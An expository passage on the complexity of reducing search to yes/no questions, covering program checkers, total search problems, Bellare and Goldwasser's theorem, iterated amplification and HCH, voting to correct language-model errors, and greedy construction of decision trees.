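Running the checker repeatedly and taking the majority verdict makes both kinds of error as rare as one likes. If P is right about x but wrong about some other input, the checker may accept or reject. Acceptance therefore applies only to P's answer on x, not to the whole program.

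For some problems, a checker can expose a false no. One example is deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. If P answers yes, the checker can use further questions to build a matching between the points one pair at a time, and then check it. If P answers no, the checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles the names in it, and asks P whether the shuffled copy matches the first network. If the networks differ, a correct program will answer yes exactly when the coin picked the first one. If they match, the shuffled copy gives no information about the toss, so P's answer fits it only half the time. A program whose original no was false has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds.

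No such trick is known for SAT, and according to Hirahara (2015), *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many*, it is not known whether NP-complete problems have checkers at all. The difficulty is in checking a no, since a yes can be checked with the search-to-decision reduction, which either produces a solution or exposes an error. Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, explain that every known way to convince a sceptic that a formula has no solution requires an answerer who can do more than decide satisfiability. The least demanding method they cite requires one who can count a formula's solutions. They also prove, under an unproved assumption about problems that take double-exponential time, that some problem in NP has no checker.

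Some problems that theorists believe are harder than SAT do have checkers. These include the hardest problems in PSPACE, because a program that solves one of them correctly is powerful enough to prove its answers, including "no" answers, to a verifier that can ask questions and use randomness.

A second answerer can also make up for the missing checker. If two oracles disagree about whether a formula is satisfiable, and one of them is always right, we can settle the disagreement by running the search-to-decision reduction with only the oracle that answered yes. If this produces a valid solution, the formula is satisfiable. If the solution fails the check, that oracle has made a mistake, so the other oracle is the reliable one and the formula is unsatisfiable. Hirahara proves that two oracles are enough for any problem that is self-reducible in the sense that requires smaller instances, and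 that the method extends to a larger group with one reliable member. Debate between AI systems also uses one answerer to check another. But the argument for trusting the no depends on one oracle never being wrong. If both can make mistakes, a failed solution shows that the oracle that answered yes is unreliable, but not that the formula is unsatisfiable.

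## When yes/no answers do not give a solution cheaply

The bit-by-bit method works for NP-complete problems because every question about a partial solution translates into the problem's own decision question. For many other problems in NP, nobody knows such a translation, and for some of them the decision question does not help find a solution at all.

### When a solution always exists

Suppose the saleswoman no longer needs the cheapest round trip and will accept any trip that she can't make cheaper by swapping the towns that follow two of her stops. The cheapest trip of all qualifies, so such a trip always exists, and she learns nothing by asking an oracle whether there is one.

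*The Relative Complexity of NP Search Problems* (Beame, Cook and colleagues, 1995) gives finding the saleswoman's trip as an example of a total search problem, meaning one in which every instance has a solution. TFNP is the class of total search problems whose solutions are short and checkable in polynomial time. The trip always exists, but no polynomial-time method is known for finding it.

Another of their examples comes from the study of cryptographic hash functions. Given a prime p and a list of n numbers, with 2ⁿ greater than p, the task is to find two different subsets whose products leave the same remainder on division by p. There are 2ⁿ subsets and at most p remainders, so at least two subsets must share one. With p = 13 and the list 2, 3, 5, 7, for example, {2} and {3, 5} both give 2. The same argument applies when p has hundreds of digits, but it doesn't show how to find the subsets.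 Beame and colleagues note that finding them is at least as hard as finding discrete logarithms modulo p, which means working out which power of one number gives another. Some widely used cryptography relies on discrete logarithms being infeasible to find.

When every instance of a search problem has a solution, an oracle for "Is there a solution?" can't make the search any easier, because it always answers "yes". If a polynomial-time procedure could find solutions with the oracle's help, we could replace each oracle call with "yes", and the procedure would find the same solutions, still in polynomial time.

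No one has proved that a hard total problem exists. Bellare and Goldwasser credit Leslie Valiant with the first result of this kind, which assumes that P differs from NP ∩ coNP, the class of decision problems in which both yes and no answers have short proofs. Let D be a problem in that class but not in P, and let a solution to an instance be a short proof of the correct answer. Every instance has a solution, but finding one reveals the answer, so no polynomial-time method can find a solution for every instance.

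### Bellare and Goldwasser's theorem

We could avoid the difficulty in this example by changing what counts as a solution. Since the answer to "Is there a solution?" is always yes, we could accept the empty string as evidence, which is trivial to find, without changing the decision problem. In general, one decision problem corresponds to many search problems, because different kinds of evidence can establish the same yes answer.

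Bellare and Goldwasser therefore count search as reducing to decision for an NP problem if it does so under at least one definition of a solution, provided solutions are short and easy to check. Their theorem is that if EE ≠ NEE, some problem in NP fails even this test. EE is the class of decision problems solvable in doubly exponential time, at most 2^(c·2ⁿ) steps for some constant c. With c = 1, that is about four billion steps for an input of five symbols. NEE is the class of decision problems for which every yes answer has a proof that can be checked within such a limit. The assumption that EE ≠ NEE is a scaled-up version of P ≠ NP, and nobody knows whether P ≠ NP alone would be enough.

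One way to prove the theorem uses a problem with very few instances worth asking about.

1. Let D be a problem in NEE but not in EE whose instances are whole numbers x. Represent each x by a string of 2ˣ zeros, and let T be the problem of deciding whether such a string represents a yes-instance of D. These strings are so long that doubly exponential time for x is only polynomial time for the string. T is therefore in NP. It isn't in P, because a polynomial-time method for T would put D in EE.
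2. Suppose some procedure finds solutions for T using yes/no answers about T. Given N zeros, it takes at most Nᵏ steps, so it can't ask about any string longer than Nᵏ. A string can get a yes only if it consists entirely of zeros and its length is a power of two. At most k·log₂N + 1 such strings are short enough.
3. We can now do without the oracle. We run the procedure with every combination of answers about those strings, of which there are at most 2Nᵏ, and check each result. If there is a solution, the run with the right answers finds it. This would be a polynomial-time method for T, which step 1 rules out.

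If N = 1,024 and k = 2, only 21 strings matter, so there are about two million combinations of answers to try. Trying every combination is infeasible for the SAT procedure, because a formula with 100 variables would require about 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

Naik, Regan and Sivakumar show in *On Quasilinear Time Complexity Theory* that adding more zeros gives a version of T with only about 2^(n^(1/k)) candidate solutions for brute force to check, for any k we choose. With k = 3, an input of 1,000 symbols has about a thousand candidates. Search still doesn't reduce to decision for this version, so finding a solution can be much harder than deciding whether one exists, even when the problem isn't especially hard.

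Every yes answer to an NP problem has a short proof, but the theorem also implies that an answerer who can decide T, and otherwise do only a polynomial amount of work, can't always produce that proof. Bellare and Goldwasser prove a similar result for conversations, under a stronger assumption that also covers randomised methods. For some NP problem, an answerer whose only extra power is deciding that problem can't reliably convince a sceptic that an answer is yes, even if the sceptic can ask a long series of randomised questions.

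T is artificial, and Bellare and Goldwasser would have liked a natural example. Their best candidate is quadratic residuosity, the problem of deciding whether some square leaves remainder x when divided by N. For N = 15 and x = 4 the answer is yes, because the squares of 2, 7, 8 and 13 all leave remainder 4. These four numbers are called the roots of 4. A method for finding roots can also be used to factor N. If we square 2 and the method gives 7 as a root, the difference between 7 and 2 is 5, which divides 15. Repeating this with random numbers soon gives a factor of any N that has at least two different odd prime factors. But nobody knows how to factor N using only yes/no answers about whether roots exist.

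### Questions fixed in advance

Researchers use a black-box setting to study how much of the SAT procedure's waiting between questions is necessary. In this setting, a non-empty set of n-bit solutions is hidden. The procedure may choose any group of n-bit strings and ask whether the group contains a solution, but it has no other information.

If we can ask p questions at once, we can divide the strings into p + 1 equal groups and ask whether each of the first p contains a solution. If every answer is no, the last group must contain one. We then repeat this within a group that has a solution. Finding an n-bit solution this way takes about n/log₂(p + 1) rounds. A 100-bit solution takes 100 rounds with one question per round and ten rounds with 1,023. Finding it in one round would take 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 questions.

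*The complexity of parallel search* (Karp, Upfal and Wigderson, 1988) studied trade-offs of this kind. Tell (2016) explains in *Lower Bounds on Black-Box Reductions of Hitting to Density Estimation* that they proved no procedure without random choices can beat the grouping method. The proof uses an adversary who makes up the answers during the search and always keeps them consistent.

Such an adversary can answer no for small groups and cross out their strings, and answer yes for large ones. Suppose every group that has received a yes still has at least m strings left. In the next round, the adversary says no to any group with fewer than m/(p + 1) strings left, and repeats this until no such group remains. Even if it says no p times, it removes fewer than pm/(p + 1) strings, so every earlier yes-group keeps more than m/(p + 1). The value of m starts at 2ⁿ and shrinks by a factor of at most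 p + 1 per round. While m is above 1, every yes-group has at least two strings left, so the adversary can reject any string the procedure names as a solution without contradicting an earlier answer.

Random choices help a great deal. In *Witness Finding in the Black-Box Setting*, Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe discuss a randomised method by Ben-David and others that asks on the order of n² questions, all in one round. The method tries to isolate one solution so that all the answers describe the same one. For each k up to n, it draws a random sample containing about one string in 2ᵏ and asks, for each position, whether the sample contains a solution with a 1 there. If there are about 2ᵏ solutions, the sample has a good chance of containing exactly one, and the answers then give every bit of it. The right k is unknown, so the method covers all of them, with about n questions for each.

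Kawachi and colleagues proved that n² questions is the best possible, up to a constant factor, when the questions are fixed in advance. An answer is informative only if it could easily have gone either way. A large group of strings almost certainly contains a solution if solutions are common, and a small group almost certainly doesn't if they are rare. Solutions can have about n levels of rarity, from one string in two to one in 2ⁿ, and a given question is useful at only a few of them. Up to constant factors, each answer therefore gives 1/n of a bit when averaged over the levels, and identifying a solution takes n bits, so the procedure needs n² answers.

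Their version of the method also tolerates more mistakes. For an n-bit solution, it still has a fair chance of success if the oracle is wrong on the order of 1/n of the possible questions, compared with 1/n² for the earlier method. For a 100-bit solution, those fractions are one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, ignoring constants.

Randomness helps less when the questions have to take a narrower form. Suppose an engineer wants to choose links that connect a set of towns without forming a loop, but can ask only whether a given set of links is free of loops. This is a special case of finding a basis of a matroid, a structure that generalises both networks and systems of vectors. In *Complexity of Parallel Computation on Matroids*, Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985) proved that finding a basis of a general matroid with n elements takes at least roughly n^(1/3) rounds, even with randomness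 and a very large but subexponential number of questions per round. Their best method took about √n rounds. For a million elements, ignoring constants, the bounds are 100 and 1,000 rounds. The gap stayed the same until *On the Parallel Complexity of Finding a Matroid Basis* narrowed it in 2025.

A procedure for SAT can read the formula, so these bounds don't determine how many questions it needs. If P equalled NP, the procedure could find a solution in polynomial time without asking any questions.

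### The time it takes to ask

The SAT procedure can take quadratic time because it has to write out its questions. Shorter questions would save time, but Naik and colleagues prove that for some functions no oracle makes this possible.

If a function maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings with no pattern, a table of its outputs contains n·2ⁿ bits. There are fewer than 2ⁿ possible yes/no questions shorter than n bits, so their answers can supply less than one bit per input on average. The procedure has to get the rest from questions of at least n bits, each of which takes at least n steps to write and gives only one bit. For some inputs, it therefore needs at least n² − n steps, or 9,900 for a 100-bit string.

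Satisfying assignments do have a pattern, so this argument doesn't cover SAT. For SAT, Naik and colleagues return to trying every answer. Suppose a reduction ran in quasi-linear time, taking about n·(log n)ᶜ steps for some constant c. It could ask at most about 2(log n)ᶜ questions longer than half the input. We could try both answers to each of those and settle the shorter questions by applying the same method to them. The length at least halves each time, so this takes only about log n levels. We can detect any wrong guesses by checking the proposed assignments.

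Every problem in NP would then have a method that needs no oracle and runs in time 2 raised to a fixed power of log n. For an input of 1,024 symbols, 2^((log₂n)²) is 2¹⁰⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

Even a more modest speedup of the reduction, to n^1.5 steps, would make SAT solvable in roughly 2^√n steps, which Stearns and Hunt had conjectured to be impossible. Still, quadratic time is a minor drawback compared with having no efficient reduction.

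### Changing the question

In 1985, Karp and colleagues asked whether search and decision problems are computationally equivalent, and answered yes for ordinary polynomial-time computation. Bellare and Goldwasser's theorem is consistent with this because it covers only reductions to the original decision problem. If we can choose a different decision problem, every search problem in NP reduces to one.

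Katz's proof uses the prefix question, "Does this instance have a solution that begins with these bits?" This question belongs to NP even when the original problem is not NP-complete, so an oracle for it always gives an m-bit solution with m + 1 questions. Naik and colleagues call this the prefix-set method. Only the last step of Katz's proof, which translates the prefix question back into the original decision question, can fail when the problem is not NP-complete.

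Knowing that 4 has a square root modulo 15 doesn't give us one. The roots are 2, 7, 8 and 13, or 0010, 0111, 1000 and 1101 in binary. We can find one by asking an oracle whether any root begins with a given prefix. It answers yes to 0, yes to 00, no to 000 and yes to 0010, which gives the root 2. For a large modulus N, these questions must be hard, since anyone who could answer them could also factor N.

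The prefix question also avoids the problem in the proof about T, where we could try every combination of answers. A question now contains a prefix as well as a string of zeros, so there can be exponentially many relevant questions, too many for that approach.

Prefix questions can, however, be much harder than the search. Suppose an instance is a formula with n variables, and a solution is either a string of n + 1 zeros or a 1 followed by an assignment that satisfies the formula. The search is trivial because the string of zeros is always a solution. But asking whether any solution begins with 1 amounts to asking whether the formula is satisfiable. Bellare and Goldwasser also describe a result by Alan Selman for problems whose original decision question is hard. If P ≠ NP, then for some of these problems, even an oracle for the original question doesn't make the prefix question easy.

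Choosing a different decision problem may not remove this mismatch. Beame and colleagues construct a setting in which every machine can use the same extra oracle and some total search problems are not equivalent to any decision problem. For those search problems, any yes/no questions whose answers are enough to find a solution are too hard to answer efficiently, even with a solver for the search problem. Proving this without the oracle would prove P ≠ NP.

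Harder questions can also let us avoid waiting for one answer before asking the next question. We can ask whether the numerically smallest solution has a 1 in a given position, instead of whether some solution does. For the earlier formula with solutions 010 and 101, the answers are no, yes and no, which give 010. We can ask all three questions at once because they concern the same solution. The n² bound doesn't apply, since these are not questions about whether a group contains a solution. But a yes no longer has an obvious short proof, because someone would have to show that no smaller solution exists.

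For a 100-bit solution that we already know exists, the options compare as follows.

| Question | Number asked | Rounds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a solution begin with these bits? | 100 | 100 | Each question waits for the last answer |
| Does this group contain a solution? (1,023 at a time) | 10,230 | 10 | Many more questions |
| Does this random sample contain a solution with a 1 here? | On the order of 10,000 | 1 | May fail to find a solution |
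| Does the smallest solution have a 1 here? | 100 | 1 | No known short proof of a yes |

We can therefore encode every search problem in NP as questions, and a feasible number of questions is enough, although the number depends on how long we can wait and which questions we may ask. The claim about trust doesn't follow, because answering the questions may be harder than doing the task. In the example with the zeros, a person who could have written down a solution at once might instead be waiting for someone to solve SAT.

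## Answering a question by asking smaller ones

A prefix question can be harder than the search it is used in. Decomposition instead splits a question into subquestions that should be easier to answer, and supplies a rule, called the aggregator, for combining the answers. Anyone who finds a subquestion too hard can split it again, until the only questions left are ones somebody can answer directly, called leaf questions.

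### Amplification

In amplification, a person H works with a machine-learning model X to answer a question Q. H writes a subquestion Q₁, which a copy of X answers. After reading the answer, H writes Q₂, and so on for a fixed number of subquestions. H then answers Q. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls the combined system Amplify^H(X).

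Iterated amplification is designed for tasks that a person can neither perform nor judge unaided, such as managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can write down good answers for a model to learn from for these tasks. But if a person, H, and several copies of the model, X, do better together than one copy alone, their joint answers can serve as training data for X. The method trains X on those answers, lets H consult the improved X, and repeats.

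One of their test tasks concerns permutations, which are ways of shuffling a set. Let σ be the permutation that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 back to 1. The task is to find where a number ends up after σ has acted on it k times, written σᵏ(x). H uses two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ¹³(1), H asks X for σ⁶(1) and gets 3. H then asks for σ⁶(3) and gets 5, and finally looks up σ(5), which is 8. The answer is right because thirteen steps around a cycle of eight numbers end in the same place as five, and five steps from 1 lead to 8. H has to wait for the first answer before writing the second question, but never has to see the whole permutation.

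If X can't yet answer questions about σ⁶, somebody has to split those too. Splitting all the way down gives the following tree.

| Question | Splits into | Number of times it arises |
|---|---|---|
| σ¹³ | Two uses of σ⁶ and one look-up | 1 |
| σ⁶ | Two uses of σ³ | 2 |
| σ³ | Three look-ups | 4 |
| σ | Nothing (a single look-up) | 13 |

The full tree needs thirteen look-ups, as many as applying σ thirteen times in a row, so splitting the question doesn't save work by itself. It does keep each person's share small, since nobody handles more than three subquestions. The total work falls once X learns to answer questions about σ⁶ directly, because H then needs only two answers from X and one look-up.

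### The training process

Christiano and his co-authors run four processes in parallel.

1. They sample questions, have H answer them with X's help, and record every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. They train a second model, H′, to predict H's decisions from these records.
3. They sample many more questions and have H′ answer them in H's place, again with X's help.
4. They train X to give the answers that H′ and X produced together.

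H′ saves H's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, so it should need far fewer examples than a model that learns the whole task.

X answers at random at first, so H can give useful answers only to questions that don't need X's help. In the permutation task, these are questions about σ² and σ³, which take only look-ups. Once X has learned them, H can use X to answer questions about σ⁴ to σ⁷, which X can then learn. The range doubles each time, so five stages reach σ⁶³. This works only if the training questions include the subquestions. A model trained only on σ¹³ would never learn σ⁶, so H couldn't use it to answer questions about σ¹³.

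*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the same idea as a series of separate systems, each answering the simpler questions needed to train the next. The paper notes that the user's combined answer only approximates the correct one. The next system learns from that approximation, including its mistakes.

X learns to reproduce the answers, not the steps, so it may find σ¹³ by a quite different method. Christiano and colleagues think this freedom is important because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

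### HCH and polynomial memory

If X learned to match the combined system perfectly, it would answer every question as H would after consulting X. Alignment researchers call this ideal HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is in effect a tree of people, with H at the top putting subquestions to copies of H, who can consult further copies, and so on down to copies who answer without help. With ten subquestions each and six levels of helpers, the tree contains over a million copies. Iterated amplification rests on the hope that one trained model can approximate the whole tree.

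Irving and colleagues compare amplification to a standard description of PSPACE as polynomial-depth recursion, in which a polynomial-time procedure takes the place of the person and every question has polynomial length.

A machine with polynomial memory can answer the question at the top of such a tree by working through one branch at a time and reusing the same memory for each, as it would for lines of play in Go. It stores only the questions on the path from the top to its current position and the answers collected so far for each. The memory needed therefore grows with the depth of the tree rather than the number of questions, which may be exponential.

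The tree can also solve any problem that a machine with polynomial memory can. Suppose m bits are enough to record the machine's complete state (the contents of its memory and its place in the program). The machine then has at most 2ᵐ states. If it stops, it can't have repeated a state, so it stops within 2ᵐ steps. To find its state after 2ᵐ steps, H asks what state it is in after half of them, then asks what state it reaches from there after the other half. This is the rule for even powers of σ, with one step of the machine in place of σ. After m halvings, each leaf question is about a single step, which anyone can work out from the machine's rules. With m = 100, the tree is 100 levels deep and has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ leaves.

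*Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that without the limit on depth, HCH can solve every problem in EXP, the class of decision problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, and theorists generally believe it is larger. In the proof, H works out what a machine's memory holds at a given place after i steps by asking what a few places held after i − 1 steps. The number i may be enormous, but it takes few digits to write, so the questions stay short. However, the chain of people consulting one another is as long as the computation.

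This assumes that every copy answers perfectly. If P and PSPACE differ, as theorists expect, a model that uses only polynomial time for each answer can't match HCH on every problem in PSPACE, however long it is trained.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and his co-authors tried the method on five small algorithmic tasks. In each, X received data and answered questions about it.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to the decomposer |
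|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where does σᵏ send x? | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of earlier variables? | 6,000 |
| Pattern sums | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Labelled trees | What is the label of the tree that contains x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest paths | How far is it from x to y along one-way links? | 24,000 |

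Training began with instances of size 8. Whenever X got at least 85 per cent of its training answers right, the researchers raised the maximum size, up to 64. A hand-written program decomposed the questions, and no person took part. Look-ups always returned correct answers.

X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers. The directly trained model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing program. These figures measure how much is needed from an outside expert, not the amount of computation. X still trained on an enormous number of questions, but H′ and X produced the answers themselves. Producing each answer took roughly as much computation as learning from it, so amplification used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

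The shortest-path task shows that a subquestion can be useful without being smaller than the original question. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, the program asks X that same question. It then gets a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If only one suggestion is next to x, the program keeps that one. If both are, it asks X about distances and keeps the one closer to y. Without a trained model, a program following this rule could keep asking itself the same question for ever. In training, the rule works because it gives X a slightly better answer than its initial one.

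The researchers acknowledge that their tests give no evidence about whether people can break down real tasks of any interest, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce. All five tasks have known algorithms, which let the researchers score the answers, but they developed amplification for tasks where no such scoring is possible. They expect realistic tasks to need far more than a few thousand examples of decomposition, though they still expect learning to decompose to take fewer resources than learning the task outright.

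### Combining answers about a transit system

Their example of a realistic task is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model trained to imitate human judgments may learn poor ones, and training it on how transit systems turn out means waiting about ten years for each new result.

H might therefore ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance, disruption and effects on the landscape. To estimate construction costs, somebody can look up comparable projects and work out how this one differs. An ordinary analyst could tackle questions at this level.

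Combining the subanswers can be hard even when each one is correct. Suppose the first design costs $100 million less to build than the second but $6 million more a year to maintain for 30 years. Without discounting, the extra maintenance comes to $180 million, so the second design is cheaper. But if H discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year, the extra maintenance is worth only about $92 million today, and the first design is cheaper. Christiano and his co-authors list subquestions that could help H choose a rate, such as what it would cost to borrow the money. Their list also includes how much people care about the present compared with the future, which is a value judgement. H has to make other value judgements too, such as how much disruption to one neighbourhood is acceptable in exchange for faster journeys across the city.

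In the permutation task, the rule for combining answers is a theorem, and anyone can check the result by following σ step by step. For the transit system, there is no independent standard, so H's way of combining the answers partly defines what a good answer is. The researchers hope that X will learn H's value judgements along with the facts. X would then also learn any bad ones, and comparing its answers with H's wouldn't reveal them.

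They argue that the decomposition needn't be efficient. Even if ten copies of X working together do only 10 per cent better than one, X still has something to learn. They also argue that a team of copies should be easier to manage than a human team, because the copies have no office politics and can work one after another. Their main evidence that teamwork would help is that human organisations often outperform individuals. This makes the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that H will find useful subquestions for a particular task.

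### How errors accumulate

Small error rates add up across subanswers, as they did across the saleswoman's questions. If H needs 100 correct subanswers and X gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, all 100 are right only about 37 per cent of the time. To raise this to 90 per cent, X would have to get each one right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

With a permutation σ, a wrong value partway through always leads to a wrong final answer unless a later mistake cancels it, because σ never sends two numbers to the same place. Other aggregators are less sensitive to errors. The average of 100 cost estimates barely changes if one of them is slightly off.

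Christiano and colleagues observed the effect in their permutation experiment. The combined system was slightly less accurate on questions at each depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several right answers from X. X was a little less accurate than the combined system it was imitating. The losses were small enough for X to learn the task anyway. Training can also repair some errors, because a model that sees many answers may learn the pattern and ignore occasional random errors. But if H and X make a mistake consistently, X learns it as part of the pattern.

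### When asking again helps

The obvious remedy is to ask X each subquestion several times and take the majority answer. If X is right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, at least two of three answers are wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Asking three times raises the chance of getting all 100 subanswers right from 37 to 97 per cent, but it triples the number of questions.

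Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on a much longer task. Their system keeps asking a language model for the next step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

When p is 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99. With a lead of three votes, the chance of completing 1,048,575 steps without a mistake is about 34 per cent. With a lead of four, it is about 99 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks are practical.

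Solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes that many steps. The player moves the disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In each call, Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the current position, the previous move and a strategy to follow, and asked for one move and the resulting position. Using a small model and a lead of three votes, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

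Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Two models can each be right 99 per cent of the time on average but differ in how much voting helps them. If one makes random slips, asking again usually corrects them. If the other is always right on 99 per cent of subquestions and always wrong on the rest, asking again produces the same mistakes. Its chance of getting all 100 randomly chosen subquestions right stays at 37 per cent however many votes are taken. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states the general result that, as the number of votes from one model grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

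Meyerson and his co-authors checked for repeated mistakes before their main run. In two trials on the same 10,000 steps, the model never failed at the same step twice. In the full run, however, one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted helped, mainly because such answers tended to be wrong on the same steps.

Using different models still leaves many shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

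A standard formula shows how much this matters. If any two votes have correlation ρ, then N votes vary as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen votes are worth fewer than two independent votes, and no number of votes is worth more than two.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Someone who could recognise a right answer would therefore have done much better by asking all fifteen than by counting their votes or relying on the best model. Redundancy is most useful for subquestions whose answers H can check, such as whether a proposed first stop is next to x.

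Voting also needs a list of subquestions to vote on. In the Towers of Hanoi run, the researchers fixed the size of each step in advance and put the strategy in the prompt. The model had a million chances to make a mistake in following the plan, but it didn't have to devise the plan itself.

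## Why choosing the questions remains hard

In the million-step puzzle, the researchers decided what to ask at each step before the model answered anything. Most tasks come without such a plan, so somebody has to make one. The simplest case is identification, in which a questioner must find out which of several listed possibilities is true.

### One locker in a thousand

Suppose the saleswoman has left her sample case in one of 1,000 numbered lockers and can't remember which. Nine yes/no questions can distinguish at most 512 lockers, so in the worst case she needs at least ten. Ten are enough if she halves the remaining lockers each time, starting with "Is the number above 500?" If she instead asks about one locker at a time, she needs about 500 questions on average and may need 999.

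Random questions are enough if someone will answer any question she asks. She could toss a coin for each locker, list the ones that came up heads, and ask whether her case is in any of them. Each list has an even chance of ruling out any particular wrong locker. After twenty lists, the expected number of wrong lockers not yet ruled out is 999/2²⁰, or about 0.001, so she almost certainly knows where her case is.

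The choice becomes hard when only some questions are available. A doctor, for example, can order only the tests that exist. *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees* (Adler and Heeringa, 2005) describes the general problem. Given a list of items, a list of yes/no tests, and the result of every test on every item, the task is to build the decision tree that identifies an item with the fewest tests on average. A decision tree specifies the first test and then the next one after each result.

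Hyafil and Rivest (1976), in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, proved that this problem is NP-complete. Their proof uses exact cover, the problem of choosing triples from a collection so that every item appears in exactly one chosen triple.

Suppose, for example, that there are only nine lockers, and the saleswoman can ask about any single locker or about certain groups of three. If the groups are 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, she asks about each group in turn, then about single lockers within the right three. This takes 30 questions in total across the nine possible locations, an average of 3.33. If the groups are 1-2-3, 3-4-5 and 5-6-1, any two of them overlap, and the best plan takes 31, an average of 3.44. She can match the first plan only if some of the groups cover lockers 1 to 6 without overlapping. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for checking whether a large collection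 contains such groups.

### Greedy questioning

A greedy questioner always picks the available question that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly, without planning ahead. Adler and Heeringa prove that for n possibilities, the average number of questions it asks is at most ln n + 1 times the average under the best plan. For 1,000 possibilities, that limit is about 7.9 times.

The proof takes the number of questions the greedy plan asks, added up over all possibilities, and divides this total among pairs of possibilities. The total equals the combined size of all the groups that the plan splits. Any plan separates each pair exactly once, at the first question whose answer differs between the two. When a question splits a group into parts of sizes a and b, it separates ab pairs, and we assign each pair a share of 1/a + 1/b. These shares add up to a + b, the size of the group. A more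 even split gives each pair a smaller share, so a greedy questioner always picks the question with the smallest share per pair.

We can now sort the same charges by where the best plan separates each pair. The charge for a pair is at most what it would have been if the greedy questioner had used the best plan's question at that point. This upper limit has one part for each member of the pair. When the best plan separates a possibility x from r others in a single split, x has a part in r charges. That part is at most 1 for the last of the r that the greedy plan separates from x. It is at most 1/2 for the second-to-last, because at least two of the r were still in the group, and at most 1/3 for the third-to-last, and so on. The parts for x add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r, which is no more than ln n + 1. Adding this up over every possibility in every group that the best plan splits gives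 the bound.

Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation for Uniform Decision*, improve the bound for n equally likely possibilities. If the best plan takes C questions on average, greedy questioning takes more by a factor of at most a constant times log n / log C. They also construct cases where the factor is that large, up to a constant. Greedy questioning is therefore closest to the best plan, as a ratio, when the best plan itself takes many questions.

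When some possibilities are much more likely than others, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than log n, unless P equals NP. When all possibilities are equally likely, researchers have ruled out only factors below 4, and they don't yet know whether a factor that grows more slowly than log n is possible.

Questions can also differ in price. Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, study a greedy rule that picks the question expected to eliminate the most possibilities per dollar. Suppose a question that splits 1,000 equally likely lockers in half costs $10, and a question about a group of 53 costs $1. The first eliminates 500 lockers on average, or 50 per dollar. The second eliminates about 100 on average, so the rule picks it. Zhuo and Nagarajan prove that, for n possibilities, the rule's average cost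 is at most 8(1 + ln n) times the lowest possible, whatever the prices and probabilities, even when questions have more than two possible answers. For 1,000 possibilities this factor is about 63, which is a weak guarantee, though the rule may do much better in practice.

Wrong answers increase the number of questions needed. If mistakes are random and the questioner can repeat a question, a method that Li and colleagues cite converts a plan averaging C questions into one averaging on the order of C · log C · log log C. The method requires independent answers each time a question is repeated, and language models often don't give them.

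Sometimes a questioner needs only one fact about the unknown item, as when a surgeon needs to know whether to operate but not exactly which disease the patient has. The best plan can then be shorter, because the questions can stop before the disease is identified, but Adler and Heeringa point out that a good plan is much harder to find. They cite a proof that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a plan whose size is within any fixed power of the smallest, unless every problem in NP is far easier than theorists believe. Splitting the possible diseases evenly is also no longer a reliable sign of progress, since a question may only separate diseases that call for the same operation.

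All of these methods also need a table of every possibility, with the answer to every question under each one. For a formula with 100 variables, the table would need a row for every assignment, which is far too many to write out. For a decision such as which of two transit systems a city should build, nobody could even say what all the rows would be.

### Hintikka on questions and proofs

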